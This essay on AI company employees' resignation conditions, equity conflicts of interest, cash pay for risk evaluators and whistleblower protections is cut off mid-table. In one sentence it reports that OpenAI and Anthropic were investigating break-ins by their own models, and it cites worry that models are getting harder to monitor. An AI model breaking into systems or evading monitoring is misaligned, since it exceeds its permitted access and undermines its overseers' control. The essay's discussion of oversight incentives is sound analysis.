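Carlsmith agreed on terms for public writing before he joined Anthropic. He would get the company's approval for anything about his own work there, but could write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he couldn't do roughly the amount and kind of public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He can observe this far more easily than Anthropic's effect on the world. But he also expected to be busy, so if he wrote little, it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic was the cause. A stricter version could count any article on an outside subject that the company asked him to withdraw or delay by more than a month.

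Carlsmith also made a broader commitment. If he concluded that working at Anthropic was a mistake, he aspired to admit it and leave. This offers little protection against self-serving bias, because a biased person, though sincere, would never reach that conclusion. He also thought that at some point Anthropic might need to drop out of the race on its own, but he didn't name an event that would show it should.

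An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, at what level of AI capability the company should stop. Speaking only for himself, he answered that no capability threshold would settle it. He would see no good reason to pause if there were a strong enough case that a very powerful AI was not trying to take over. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of building it. Between these extremes, his answer would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and competitors to act or just make the company look foolish, which he considered a difficult political judgment.

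This is a good argument against a simple rule for pausing a company, but a weaker one against a personal condition for resigning, because an employee who leaves too early does much less damage than a company that stops too early. For uncertain cases, an employee could also write a condition about procedure, such as leaving if the company continues after a serious warning without giving staff its written reasons within 30 days. The employee would then not have to predict how the rest of the world would react to a pause.

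Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has similarly objected that people who draw bright lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. That is a reason to give a condition an expiry date and a slow procedure for changing it. Without any line, though, people have to decide during the crisis, when they have the most to lose.

One OpenAI researcher reports committing on the first day not to work on anything harmful, including capabilities research. The researcher considers this experience unusual and mentions having a relaxed first manager and an established reputation in machine learning. A newcomer who depends on a manager's approval would find the same commitment harder to keep.

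Someone at OpenAI proposed a pledge online for safety staff at AI companies. Signers would do no capabilities work and would take on a project, even one labelled as safety, only if it was net positive. One reader worried that the pledge would give signers even more reason to persuade themselves that their projects were good. The proposer later added a promise to stay in touch with respected safety researchers outside the companies and expose ideas to their criticism. This promise is the easiest part of the pledge to check, since a signer could name the critics and record when they last spoke.

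### Whether commitments hold when they become costly

There seems to be no public case of an AI company employee who named a specific event in advance, saw it happen and left because of it. The nearest thing is a 2018 pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed it as an organisation, and Hassabis, his co-founder Shane Legg and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed it personally.

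In April 2026, news reports revealed that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract says nobody should use the AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had campaigned internally against such a deal, then resigned. He argued that people who keep building AI for the Pentagon are supporting autonomous weapons, and that those who signed the pledge should explain how staying is consistent with it, renounce it, or quit. Hassabis, Legg and Dean were still at Google when he wrote this. Turner knew of only one other person who had left over the deal.

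A signer could reply that selling AI without a firm ban on one use is different from supporting that use. The pledge can't settle the argument, because it doesn't define "support" or specify what a signer must do if their employer does something the pledge forbids. It may still have had some influence. Unlike the rest of Google's leadership, Dean publicly backed Anthropic in court after the Pentagon penalised it for refusing similar terms.

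Companies have also withdrawn promises before having to keep them. Google's 2018 AI principles said it would not pursue weapons or some kinds of surveillance, and that year it dropped a bid for a $10 billion contract. In February 2025, Google removed these prohibitions. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, but later said that the principles had not changed, because they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner replied that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

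Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, included something close to a trigger, a commitment to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this commitment. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a company that pauses while level with its rivals may hand them the lead, but the same argument was available in 2023. An employee who had planned to resign if Anthropic broke its promise to pause would have had no promise left to enforce, so the condition in the table specifies the date of the policy and counts deleting a commitment as breaking it.

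Experiments on personal commitments give somewhat more encouraging results. In the Philippines, the economists Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account. Those who accepted deposited money over six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if not, it went to charity. Only 11% of the smokers accepted. Still, everyone offered the account, including those who declined, was on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and a difference remained in surprise tests at 12 months, when no money was at stake. If the offer affected only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

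The smokers couldn't dispute a urine test, and they lost money if they broke their commitment. An employee usually loses money by keeping a commitment to resign, because they give up a salary and perhaps unvested equity. An employee who would lose $300,000 by leaving, and would give up at most $200,000 to avoid breaking their word, will probably stay. A $150,000 deposit that went to charity if they stayed would make leaving the cheaper choice. But the deposit would also give them another reason to argue that the event hadn't really happened, so the deposit's holder must have the final say on whether it did.

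If only one employee in nine would sign a resignation condition, the signers are likely to be those who were already most willing to leave. Even if their conditions are well written, the company could learn little from them about how the other employees would behave.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention than most resignations from AI companies, but it doesn't seem to have followed from a condition he had set in advance. Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, he raised his concerns with his managers and considered a safety role. He decided that even safety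 work at Anthropic felt like being "complicit in the race". Before he left, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher who had quit OpenAI, told him he was making the right decision.

Coxon then announced on X that he was leaving and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. His breaking point was that models were becoming harder to monitor while the companies were under pressure to win. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the race to make companies cut corners.

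Neither account mentions a condition for resigning that was set in advance. If Coxon had published one when he joined in May, readers could have checked which event changed his mind over the next four months. Instead they had to rely on his general judgment. The equity he gave up is good evidence of his sincerity, but he was not reporting a particular breach, and Gizmodo noted that he acknowledged he was revealing no hidden secrets.

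A single resignation is weak evidence about whether a large company is behaving responsibly, even when the person is plainly sincere. Suppose each of 2,000 employees has a 0.1% chance per year of resigning with a public warning even if the company behaves responsibly. There would be at least one such resignation in 86% of years. If irresponsible behaviour raised each person's chance to 0.5%, at least one a year would be almost certain. Seeing a resignation would therefore raise the odds that the company is irresponsible by a factor of only 1 / 0.86, or about 1.2. Outsiders would learn more from the number of resignations, because they should expect two a year from a responsible company and ten from an irresponsible one.

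Coxon's announcement also prompted colleagues to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Common Dreams quotes his later clarification that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He said companies continued because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

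These statements are arguably more informative than the resignation. Hubinger and Marks had reasons to keep quiet because they still worked for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. They might not have spoken that week if Coxon had stayed.

On 5 October, Coxon testified to New York City Council, which was considering new restrictions on AI companies. He called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models and thought that a proposed "kill switch" for rogue systems would not be enough in the long run, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Turner and Kokotajlo testified remotely. Within a week of Coxon's posts, Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators. The commitment also followed a summer of security incidents and pressure from staff, so it is hard to know how much Coxon's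 resignation contributed to it.

### Leaving, staying or refusing the work

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about what an employee should do. Hubinger and Marks largely shared Coxon's view of the danger, but they kept their jobs. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it. He didn't claim that the work was fake.

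Anyone can verify that Coxon has left Anthropic, but an employee who claims to be a cautious influence inside can rarely prove it and may overestimate their effect. Leaving also takes a person away from colleagues whose shared assumptions may be distorting their judgment. Some critics add that respected people who stay contribute to safety-washing, even if their own work does no harm.

The main argument for staying, as for taking such a job, is that a replacement would probably care less about safety. The effect adds up if many people leave. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried, half of those leave, and one in five of their replacements is worried. The worried share falls from 40% to 24%. One participant in an online discussion feared that an exodus would slow AI by 1% while reducing awareness of risk in the field by 10%. Both numbers are guesses, but the worry is reasonable,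 since a company with fewer concerned staff may disclose fewer incidents and oppose regulation more strongly.

Whether the fall from 40% to 24% matters depends on whether the worried staff had been changing any decisions. Opponents of staying also point out that people who leave keep working, so the right comparison is between a year of effort inside the company and a year outside it, perhaps campaigning for regulation or working at a safety nonprofit. The audience Coxon reached is evidence for leaving, but people who leave later shouldn't expect the same response. One commenter inferred from the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage that he must have approached a journalist before he posted. A written condition would give an employee time to make preparations like that, build up savings and check what any exit agreement would allow them to say.

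Turner's campaign at Google gives mixed evidence about whether employees can influence a company from within. He gathered about 250 signatures on an internal petition, encouraged Dean to sign the legal brief supporting Anthropic, and wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military AI. The *New York Times* reported that the brief made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google. But the final contract contained no binding restriction on weapons, and Turner concluded that even very senior employees with ethical concerns had little effect. They may have prevented something worse, though he thought the terms were close to the worst he could have imagined. He also couldn't see everything his superiors did, and much of the account comes from his own descriptions of private conversations.

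Employees can also stay and openly refuse work they think is harmful. Supporters argue that a company will hesitate to fire a respected researcher for this, because colleagues and journalists would notice. A dismissal may draw more attention than a resignation, and if the company keeps the researcher, other staff learn that they can refuse too.

Critics reply that a company can give the person an unimportant job and wait for a better excuse to fire them. Outsiders will also struggle to verify a partial refusal, and the employee can gradually narrow the list of tasks that they consider harmful. Safety staff will find it especially hard to decide what to refuse, because managers will mostly ask them to do work labelled as safety, and its harm may be indirect. Refusing openly is at least honest, unlike secretly doing the work badly, which some people have suggested. An employee who did that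 would deceive their colleagues and give the company a good reason to ignore any later warning.

A written condition can combine refusal with resignation. For example, an employee could list three kinds of task they won't do and tell their manager before joining. If the company assigned such a task anyway, the employee would refuse in writing. If the company insisted, or removed the employee from all safety decisions within 60 days, they would resign. The employee would keep their influence as long as the company respected the refusal, and would have decided in advance when to leave.

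### A conditional pledge and a cheaper letter

One researcher who leaves barely slows an AI company down, and competitors carry on as before. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge to deal with this. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading company made the same promise. If nᵢ is the number of signers at company i, the pledge takes effect when

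min(n₁, n₂, …, n₇) ≥ N.

The seven companies on the provisional list are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. They would give their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the company.

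Secrecy protects signers from retaliation and may also help keep the coalition together. Turner had worried that if several senior colleagues threatened to quit together, Google could offer the most valuable ones large retention bonuses and weaken the others' resolve. A company can't easily do this if it doesn't know who has signed. But nobody has found a way to check that someone works at a company without some risk that the employer will notice.

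Nothing happens unless even the least willing company reaches N. If each of the seven independently had a 70% chance of reaching N, all seven would do so only 8% of the time. With four companies, the chance would be 24%. But one reader estimated that the developers they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stoppage that left those developers out would let them take the lead. A shorter K would make this less likely but leave less time for safety research and legislation.

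N also has to be large enough to matter. Fifty absent researchers would hardly slow a company that employs thousands, unless they were people it couldn't replace. The number needed may rise as AI systems take over more of the research. Signers could also lose their jobs, and those in the United States on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers in China might face consequences from the state as well as from their employers.

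The proposal's author expects signatures to impress governments even before the pledge takes effect, because signers would have agreed to a personal sacrifice. But people who doubt that every company will ever reach N give up little by signing, provided their names stay secret. The tally would become strong evidence only as the companies approached N and signers had to expect to actually stop work. The author wants to first survey staff on which N and K they would accept. The pledge remains a proposal, and the author was not in a position to lead it.

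AI company staff have taken a less demanding collective step. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of several leading companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter called for tools to deliberately slow the pace of automated AI development, but it didn't commit anyone to stop work if those tools never appeared.

A lone resignation can come from one unusually anxious person, but 1,300 signatures show that it is fairly common for people inside these companies to want some way of slowing down. Nolan attributes later training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic partly to this growing concern, though both companies were also investigating break-ins by their own models. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than the best it had released, so any pause there was limited.

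The letter could also be a starting point for a conditional pledge. Its organisers could ask the signers in confidence whether they would stop work for one, three or six months, and how many colleagues would have to join them. If only 5% agreed to a month, that would be about 65 people across all the companies, too few for a serious stoppage. If half agreed, the organisers would have a realistic value for N and a good reason to work out how to verify signers.

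## Declining equity or taking pay in cash

An employee who resigns from an AI company usually gives up shares they have not yet earned. One who stays and argues for delaying a model may lower the value of the shares they already own. Taking pay in cash removes the second cost, and an employee can often do it without a change in company rules. But it can mean turning down a great deal of money, especially since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

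### How the stake builds up

In an equity grant, a company promises an employee shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. The employee earns them gradually, often over four years, through a process called vesting. Coxon told Axios that nothing vests at Anthropic in the first six months.

Staff at a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. In May 2025, Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in August 2026.

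Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed yet, so its staff still depend on the company to arrange share sales. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut the valuation it wants from private investors to $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion.

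The cost of a safety decision to someone who holds equity is

cost = number of shares × share price × fraction by which the price falls.

A commenter on Adam Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Four years of equity at $600,000 a year is worth $2.4 million at the original share price. If the shares grow tenfold, the stake is worth $24 million, and a decision that cuts the company's value by 20% costs the employee $4.8 million. Tenfold growth is realistic for someone who joined Anthropic in early 2025. The company's valuation has risen about 24-fold since then, though each share has gained less because the company issued new ones.

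Most of Anthropic's staff would lose a lot of money if its share price fell. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026) gives estimates from Hill, a platform that tracks shares in private companies. At the offer price, about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in shares, 2,800 held more than $10 million, and 600 held more than $100 million. A 20% fall would cost more than half the staff at least $2 million each, or about seven years of the mid-level cash pay given above.

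The expected cost of speaking up is smaller, because one person rarely decides alone whether to release a model. If a warning raises the chance of a damaging delay by 10 percentage points, it costs the holder of the $24 million stake an expected $480,000. An executive who can order the delay alone would bear the full loss, and probably owns much more.

### What each alternative removes

The table applies five alternatives to the $24 million stake, assuming that all of it has vested.

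| Arrangement | Holder's own loss if the price falls 20% | Interests that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | $4.8 million | All of them |
| Refuse equity | None | Salary, career and any shares in other AI companies |
| Cash for risk evaluators only | None for evaluators | The managers who act on their findings still hold equity |
| Cash for all staff | None for staff | Founders and investors still own shares, and salaries depend on the company's income |
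| Sell 45% early | $2.6 million | The other 55%, plus any new grants |
| Pledge half to charity | $2.4 million | The half that the holder keeps, and the charity's half |

The 45% comes from Anthropic's rules. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most staff need a trading plan that sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The law requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees.

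Prearranged trading plans make insider trading harder, but they can't remove a conflict of interest at short notice. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in January has to keep their shares while deciding how strongly to report it. If a sale is already planned for February, they have a reason to delay the report until March. Anyone taking a job that involves judging risk should therefore finish selling before they start.

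Replacing everyone's equity with cash would be expensive. The commenter who estimated pay calculated that replacing $600,000 of equity for each of 1,000 employees would cost $600 million a year. At Anthropic's present headcount, it would cost about $3.2 billion a year. The company could afford this for some time, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Doing the same for only 100 risk evaluators would cost $60 million a year.

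The broader change could also make it easier for a company to pause, since staff would have less financial reason to oppose a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who build the most advanced models could threaten to join competitors, and that fear of losing them gives a company a strong incentive never to pause. One reader suggested paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and another suggested buying back the shares they already had. Cash wouldn't stop bored researchers from leaving for a competitor, but it would keep them from losing most of their savings when their employer paused.

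### Why a donation pledge leaves an interest in the share price

Many Anthropic employees have promised to give shares away. One described the company's matching terms in an online discussion. Anthropic adds three shares for every one that relatively early employees give, on up to half of their equity, and one for every one that later employees give, on up to a quarter. The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity and expected to donate most of the rest.

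A pledge like this reduces what the donor can lose personally. But the donor presumably cares about the charities too, and a fall in the share price would leave them with less. Let S be the value of the stake, g the fraction pledged, m the number of shares the company adds for each one pledged, and w the value the donor places on a dollar for charity compared with a dollar for themselves. If the share price falls by a fraction d, the loss as the donor values it is

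d × S × [(1 − g) + w × g × (1 + m)].

Without a pledge the loss is d × S, so the pledge weakens the donor's interest in the share price only if w × (1 + m) is less than 1. With a three-to-one match, this means w has to be below a quarter. Someone who cares about a dollar for charity even half as much as a dollar for themselves has more reason to protect the share price after making the pledge than before.

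In the example, a donor who pledges half of the $24 million keeps $12 million, and the charities can expect $48 million with the match. A 20% fall costs the donor $2.4 million and the charities $9.6 million. A generous person may find the charities' loss harder to accept, and may find it easier to justify avoiding, because protecting a large donation doesn't feel selfish.

Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch estimates that staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company will add about $53 billion, depending on the share price when the shares are transferred. Some of this money will probably go to AI safety groups, giving those groups their own reason to want Anthropic to do well.

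Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity. Dario Amodei had about 245 million shares at the end of September, including some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They were worth about $23.8 billion at the first day's closing price. If he gives away 80%, a 20% fall from that price would still cost him about $950 million and his charities about $3.8 billion.

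Anthropic has created a special class of shares that lets employees vote on certain matters, and thezvi reports that the number of votes each person gets depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged. An employee who refused equity to avoid a conflict of interest would have nothing to pledge, so they would presumably get few or no votes.

A donation can remove an employee's financial interest if the employee gives away vested shares immediately and the charity sells them on receipt. Promising a fixed sum, say $5 million, is worse than promising shares, because the donor owes the same amount even if the share price falls.

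### Paying the people who judge risk in cash

Scholl proposed cash pay only for the staff who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. He pointed out that AI companies pay nearly all their staff, including these people, substantially in equity. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people whose job is to raise the alarm risk losing huge sums if they do. Scholl thought that paying them in cash was a simple way to avoid this.

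The main objection is that a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. If an evaluator with $24 million in shares says that the company must stop, colleagues can't easily dismiss this as disloyalty or lack of commitment. Scholl replied that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should do what it agreed to in advance. In Scholl's view, a company's risk management is broken if its response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost them. One commenter agreed but did not expect companies' processes to work that well, and still concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash.

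Both sides of this argument can be right, depending on how the company responds. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being too dangerous to release. An evaluator paid in cash issues warnings for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An evaluator with equity is more reluctant and issues them for 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. The equity holder is therefore 20 times as likely to warn about a dangerous model as a safe one, compared with 8 times for the evaluator paid in cash. After a warning, the probability that the model is dangerous is 69% if it came from the equity holder and 47% if it came from the other evaluator. But the equity holder also misses 60% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the evaluator paid in cash.

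If the company delays a release whenever the chance of danger is above 30%, paying evaluators in cash stops twice as many dangerous models as paying them in equity. If it delays only when the chance is above 50%, the cash-paid evaluator's warnings never stop a release, and the equity holder is more useful. A company that would release a model with a 47% chance of being too dangerous has a more serious problem than how it pays evaluators, which is close to Scholl's point.

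The case for declining equity also depends on the audience. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's move to Anthropic thought that people talking to the public should be as free of financial interests as possible, because outsiders struggle to tell what benefits the company. Many already believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. Inside the company, though, an equity holder can tell colleagues that they would all lose money from a delay and should delay anyway. This is a reason for a company to have some senior staff with equity who support the evaluators, but a weak reason to give equity to the evaluators themselves.

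Readers of Scholl's proposal suggested other ways to pay evaluators. One suggestion was to pay them nothing until events proved them right, and then award them a huge prize. Another reader objected that this would exclude people without other income and leave the rest short of money, making them easier to influence. Another suggestion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI improved the world massively and safely. This would reward the right outcome, but somebody would have to judge whether it had happened, and the holders would have a large financial interest in that judgment.

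### Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

A commenter told Carlsmith that anyone evaluating Claude's character should, as a basic precaution, make sure they would not lose a fortune by concluding that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing equity would remove much of it, but he decided to accept equity for the time being.

He reasoned that the money could do a lot of good if he donated it, and he guessed that people who share his concern for doing good should be glad that some Anthropic employees had accepted equity. He also acknowledged giving weight to his own interests, including security, freedom to change careers, the ability to fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps have children. To limit the bias, he planned to live so that he could comfortably afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose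 value.

He was also unsure which general rule would be best. If a company paid all its staff in cash, nobody would have this conflict. If it paid only safety staff in cash, with the same total pay as others, they would lose nothing at the start. But if people expected safety staff to give up their equity without replacement, those staff would earn far less than colleagues who make models more capable, and researchers who care about both safety and money might choose the better-paid work. This is a strong argument against pressing individuals to refuse equity without replacing it, but not against Scholl's proposal, as long as the cash matches what the evaluator gives up.

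Carlsmith said that he would keep thinking about the equity and might give it up later, for instance if his influence at the company grew. He did not name an event that would make him do so. As the shares rise in value, it gets harder to give them up and to judge fairly whether to do so. He could have committed to selling them before taking part in any decision to release a model.

The Anthropic employee who considered equity only a tiny part of the pressure on his judgment had some evidence for this. He often argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he did. He had considered ways to give up all his equity irrevocably, but mainly so that the company would have someone who was visibly free of this bias. His memory can't prove that the shares didn't influence him, but experiments provide slightly better evidence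 about this kind of influence.

### Whether incentives change beliefs or only statements

If money affected only what people say, a company could get honest answers by asking in private. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). Participants read the same information about a fictional company for sale, and each played the buyer, the seller or an auditor for one of them. The auditors first valued the company publicly, then privately estimated its true value. The researchers offered to pay them more the closer their private estimate came to the judgment of impartial experts.

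The private estimates remained biased. The sellers' auditors gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did, according to Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's 2002 account in the *Harvard Business Review*. The auditors were being paid to be accurate by then, so most of them probably believed their own numbers. In a related study, 139 professional auditors judged a company's ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve the accounts than those who imagined working for someone else.

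These results make the employee's claim harder to accept, because the auditors would presumably have called themselves objective too. They also count against relying on cash pay alone. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman attribute the bias to affiliation with an interested party, and a risk evaluator paid in cash is still affiliated with the company. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the bias would remain at an AI company whose staff had no equity.

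Disclosing a financial interest is much cheaper than removing it, and the employee disclosed his before defending his judgment. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can make advice worse. Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. The researchers paid some advisers more when the participant's estimate was accurate and others more when it was high. They told only some of the participants about the second arrangement.

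Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they made larger errors and earned less than those who didn't know. The advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt freer to do so once they had given a warning.

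An AI researcher who writes "I hold equity" above an essay has a reputation to protect, unlike the advisers, who were dealing with strangers in a one-off game. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. A company could use this effect by offering its evaluators cash or equity of equal value and publishing which one each signatory of a risk report chose.

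### People who judged without equity

Several people with influence over AI companies have had no equity in them. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, though he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. He has nonetheless led the company through very fast commercial growth. He had other wealth, including investments in businesses that deal with OpenAI, and his position gives him power and status even without equity.

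OpenAI's independent directors also had no equity when they and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, dismissed Altman in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reversed its decision. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. This is the clearest case in which people with and without equity took opposite sides, but the staff also had other reasons. Many liked Altman, and the board had accused him of a lack of candour without explaining much.

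At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The company intends the trustees to have no financial interest in it, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. There seems to be no public case of the trustees stopping something Anthropic's managers wanted to do. They may have agreed with the managers or persuaded them privately. They may also have had little power, since thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

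In 2024, OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose vested shares rather than sign the company's exit agreement. Jacob Coxon criticised both OpenAI, whose shares he still held, and Anthropic, whose shares he had given up. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger. Their holdings aren't public, but nearly all Anthropic staff have more than $1 million in shares, so they probably do too. If so, equity did not stop them from believing the danger was serious or from saying so. They disagreed with Coxon about whether to keep working at Anthropic, which is the decision that affects their equity most directly.

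Equity also affects which staff remain to be polled. Andrew Benson, who founded Hill, told CNN that few people had left Anthropic, since they knew what leaving would cost them. Some who stayed may think the company does harm and might have left if it had paid them in cash. Switching to cash could therefore reduce the number of critics in a staff poll, which is another reason to include former staff.

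### Writing the rule

The hardest part of Scholl's proposal is deciding who counts as a risk evaluator. He mentioned company leaders, safety staff and the people who attack models to find their weaknesses. One commenter worried about how much influence other employees would keep over release decisions, and how hard it would be to move people in and out of the role. A workable definition would cover anyone who writes or signs a risk report, anyone who can approve or delay a release, and anyone who sets those people's pay.

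This definition includes the chief executive. If he already owned billions of dollars in shares, paying him a cash salary would make no difference. He would have to sell the shares or leave the final decision on dangerous models to someone without equity, such as a committee of directors that the trustees appoint.

The contract also has to fix the cash amount in advance, at the value of the share grant on the day the company makes it. If an evaluator instead receives whatever the shares would have been worth on each vesting date, the payment still rises and falls with the share price. The evaluator should sell any existing shares before taking the job, own no individual shares in other AI companies, and receive no bonus that depends on sales. The company should also promise not to give them equity for two years after they leave the role. Otherwise, someone who expects to move to a product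 team next year will already have an interest in the company's success.

A company that doubts these measures are necessary could check how equity affects its own staff's judgments. Benson noted that a junior person who joined Anthropic in 2023 or 2024 will probably make much more than a senior person who joined early in 2026. Stakes can also differ a lot between people who joined just before and just after a funding round that raised the share price. An outside researcher could ask both groups to estimate the same risks anonymously. If 30 people in each group answered a yes-or-no question, a gap of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be chance, so the researcher would need to combine several funding rounds. If people with much larger stakes consistently gave lower estimates of the risk than people in otherwise similar jobs, that would be good evidence that equity affects their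 judgment.

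## Legal and contractual protection for staff who speak up

An employee who holds no shares in an AI company can still lose their job for criticising it. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids, and most laws don't protect an employee who tells the board that their team does harm. Whistleblower laws protect only certain kinds of report. Contracts and company policies can protect more kinds, though the employer usually writes them.

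### How the protection works

A whistleblower law has to define whom it covers, what they may report and to whom, what counts as retaliation, and what the remedy is. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 but Congress has not passed, shows how a law could do this for AI companies.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), they could report "AI violations" and security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology. A violation could be a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to the public. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that staff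 would not have to prove that anyone broke the law, as long as they acted in good faith.

Staff could report to a regulator, to Congress or to someone senior inside the company, according to a summary by Quiver Quantitative. The list does not include journalists or the public. AIWI, the nonprofit that is surveying AI company staff, wants Congress to add public disclosure for cases where other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

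The bill before the U.S. Congress defines retaliation broadly to include dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment, and blacklisting, which can hurt someone who has already left. An employee who suffered any of these could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and go to federal court if there was no decision within 180 days. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and the bill would stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

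Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so many of these laws require the employee to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

### The law in December 2026

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
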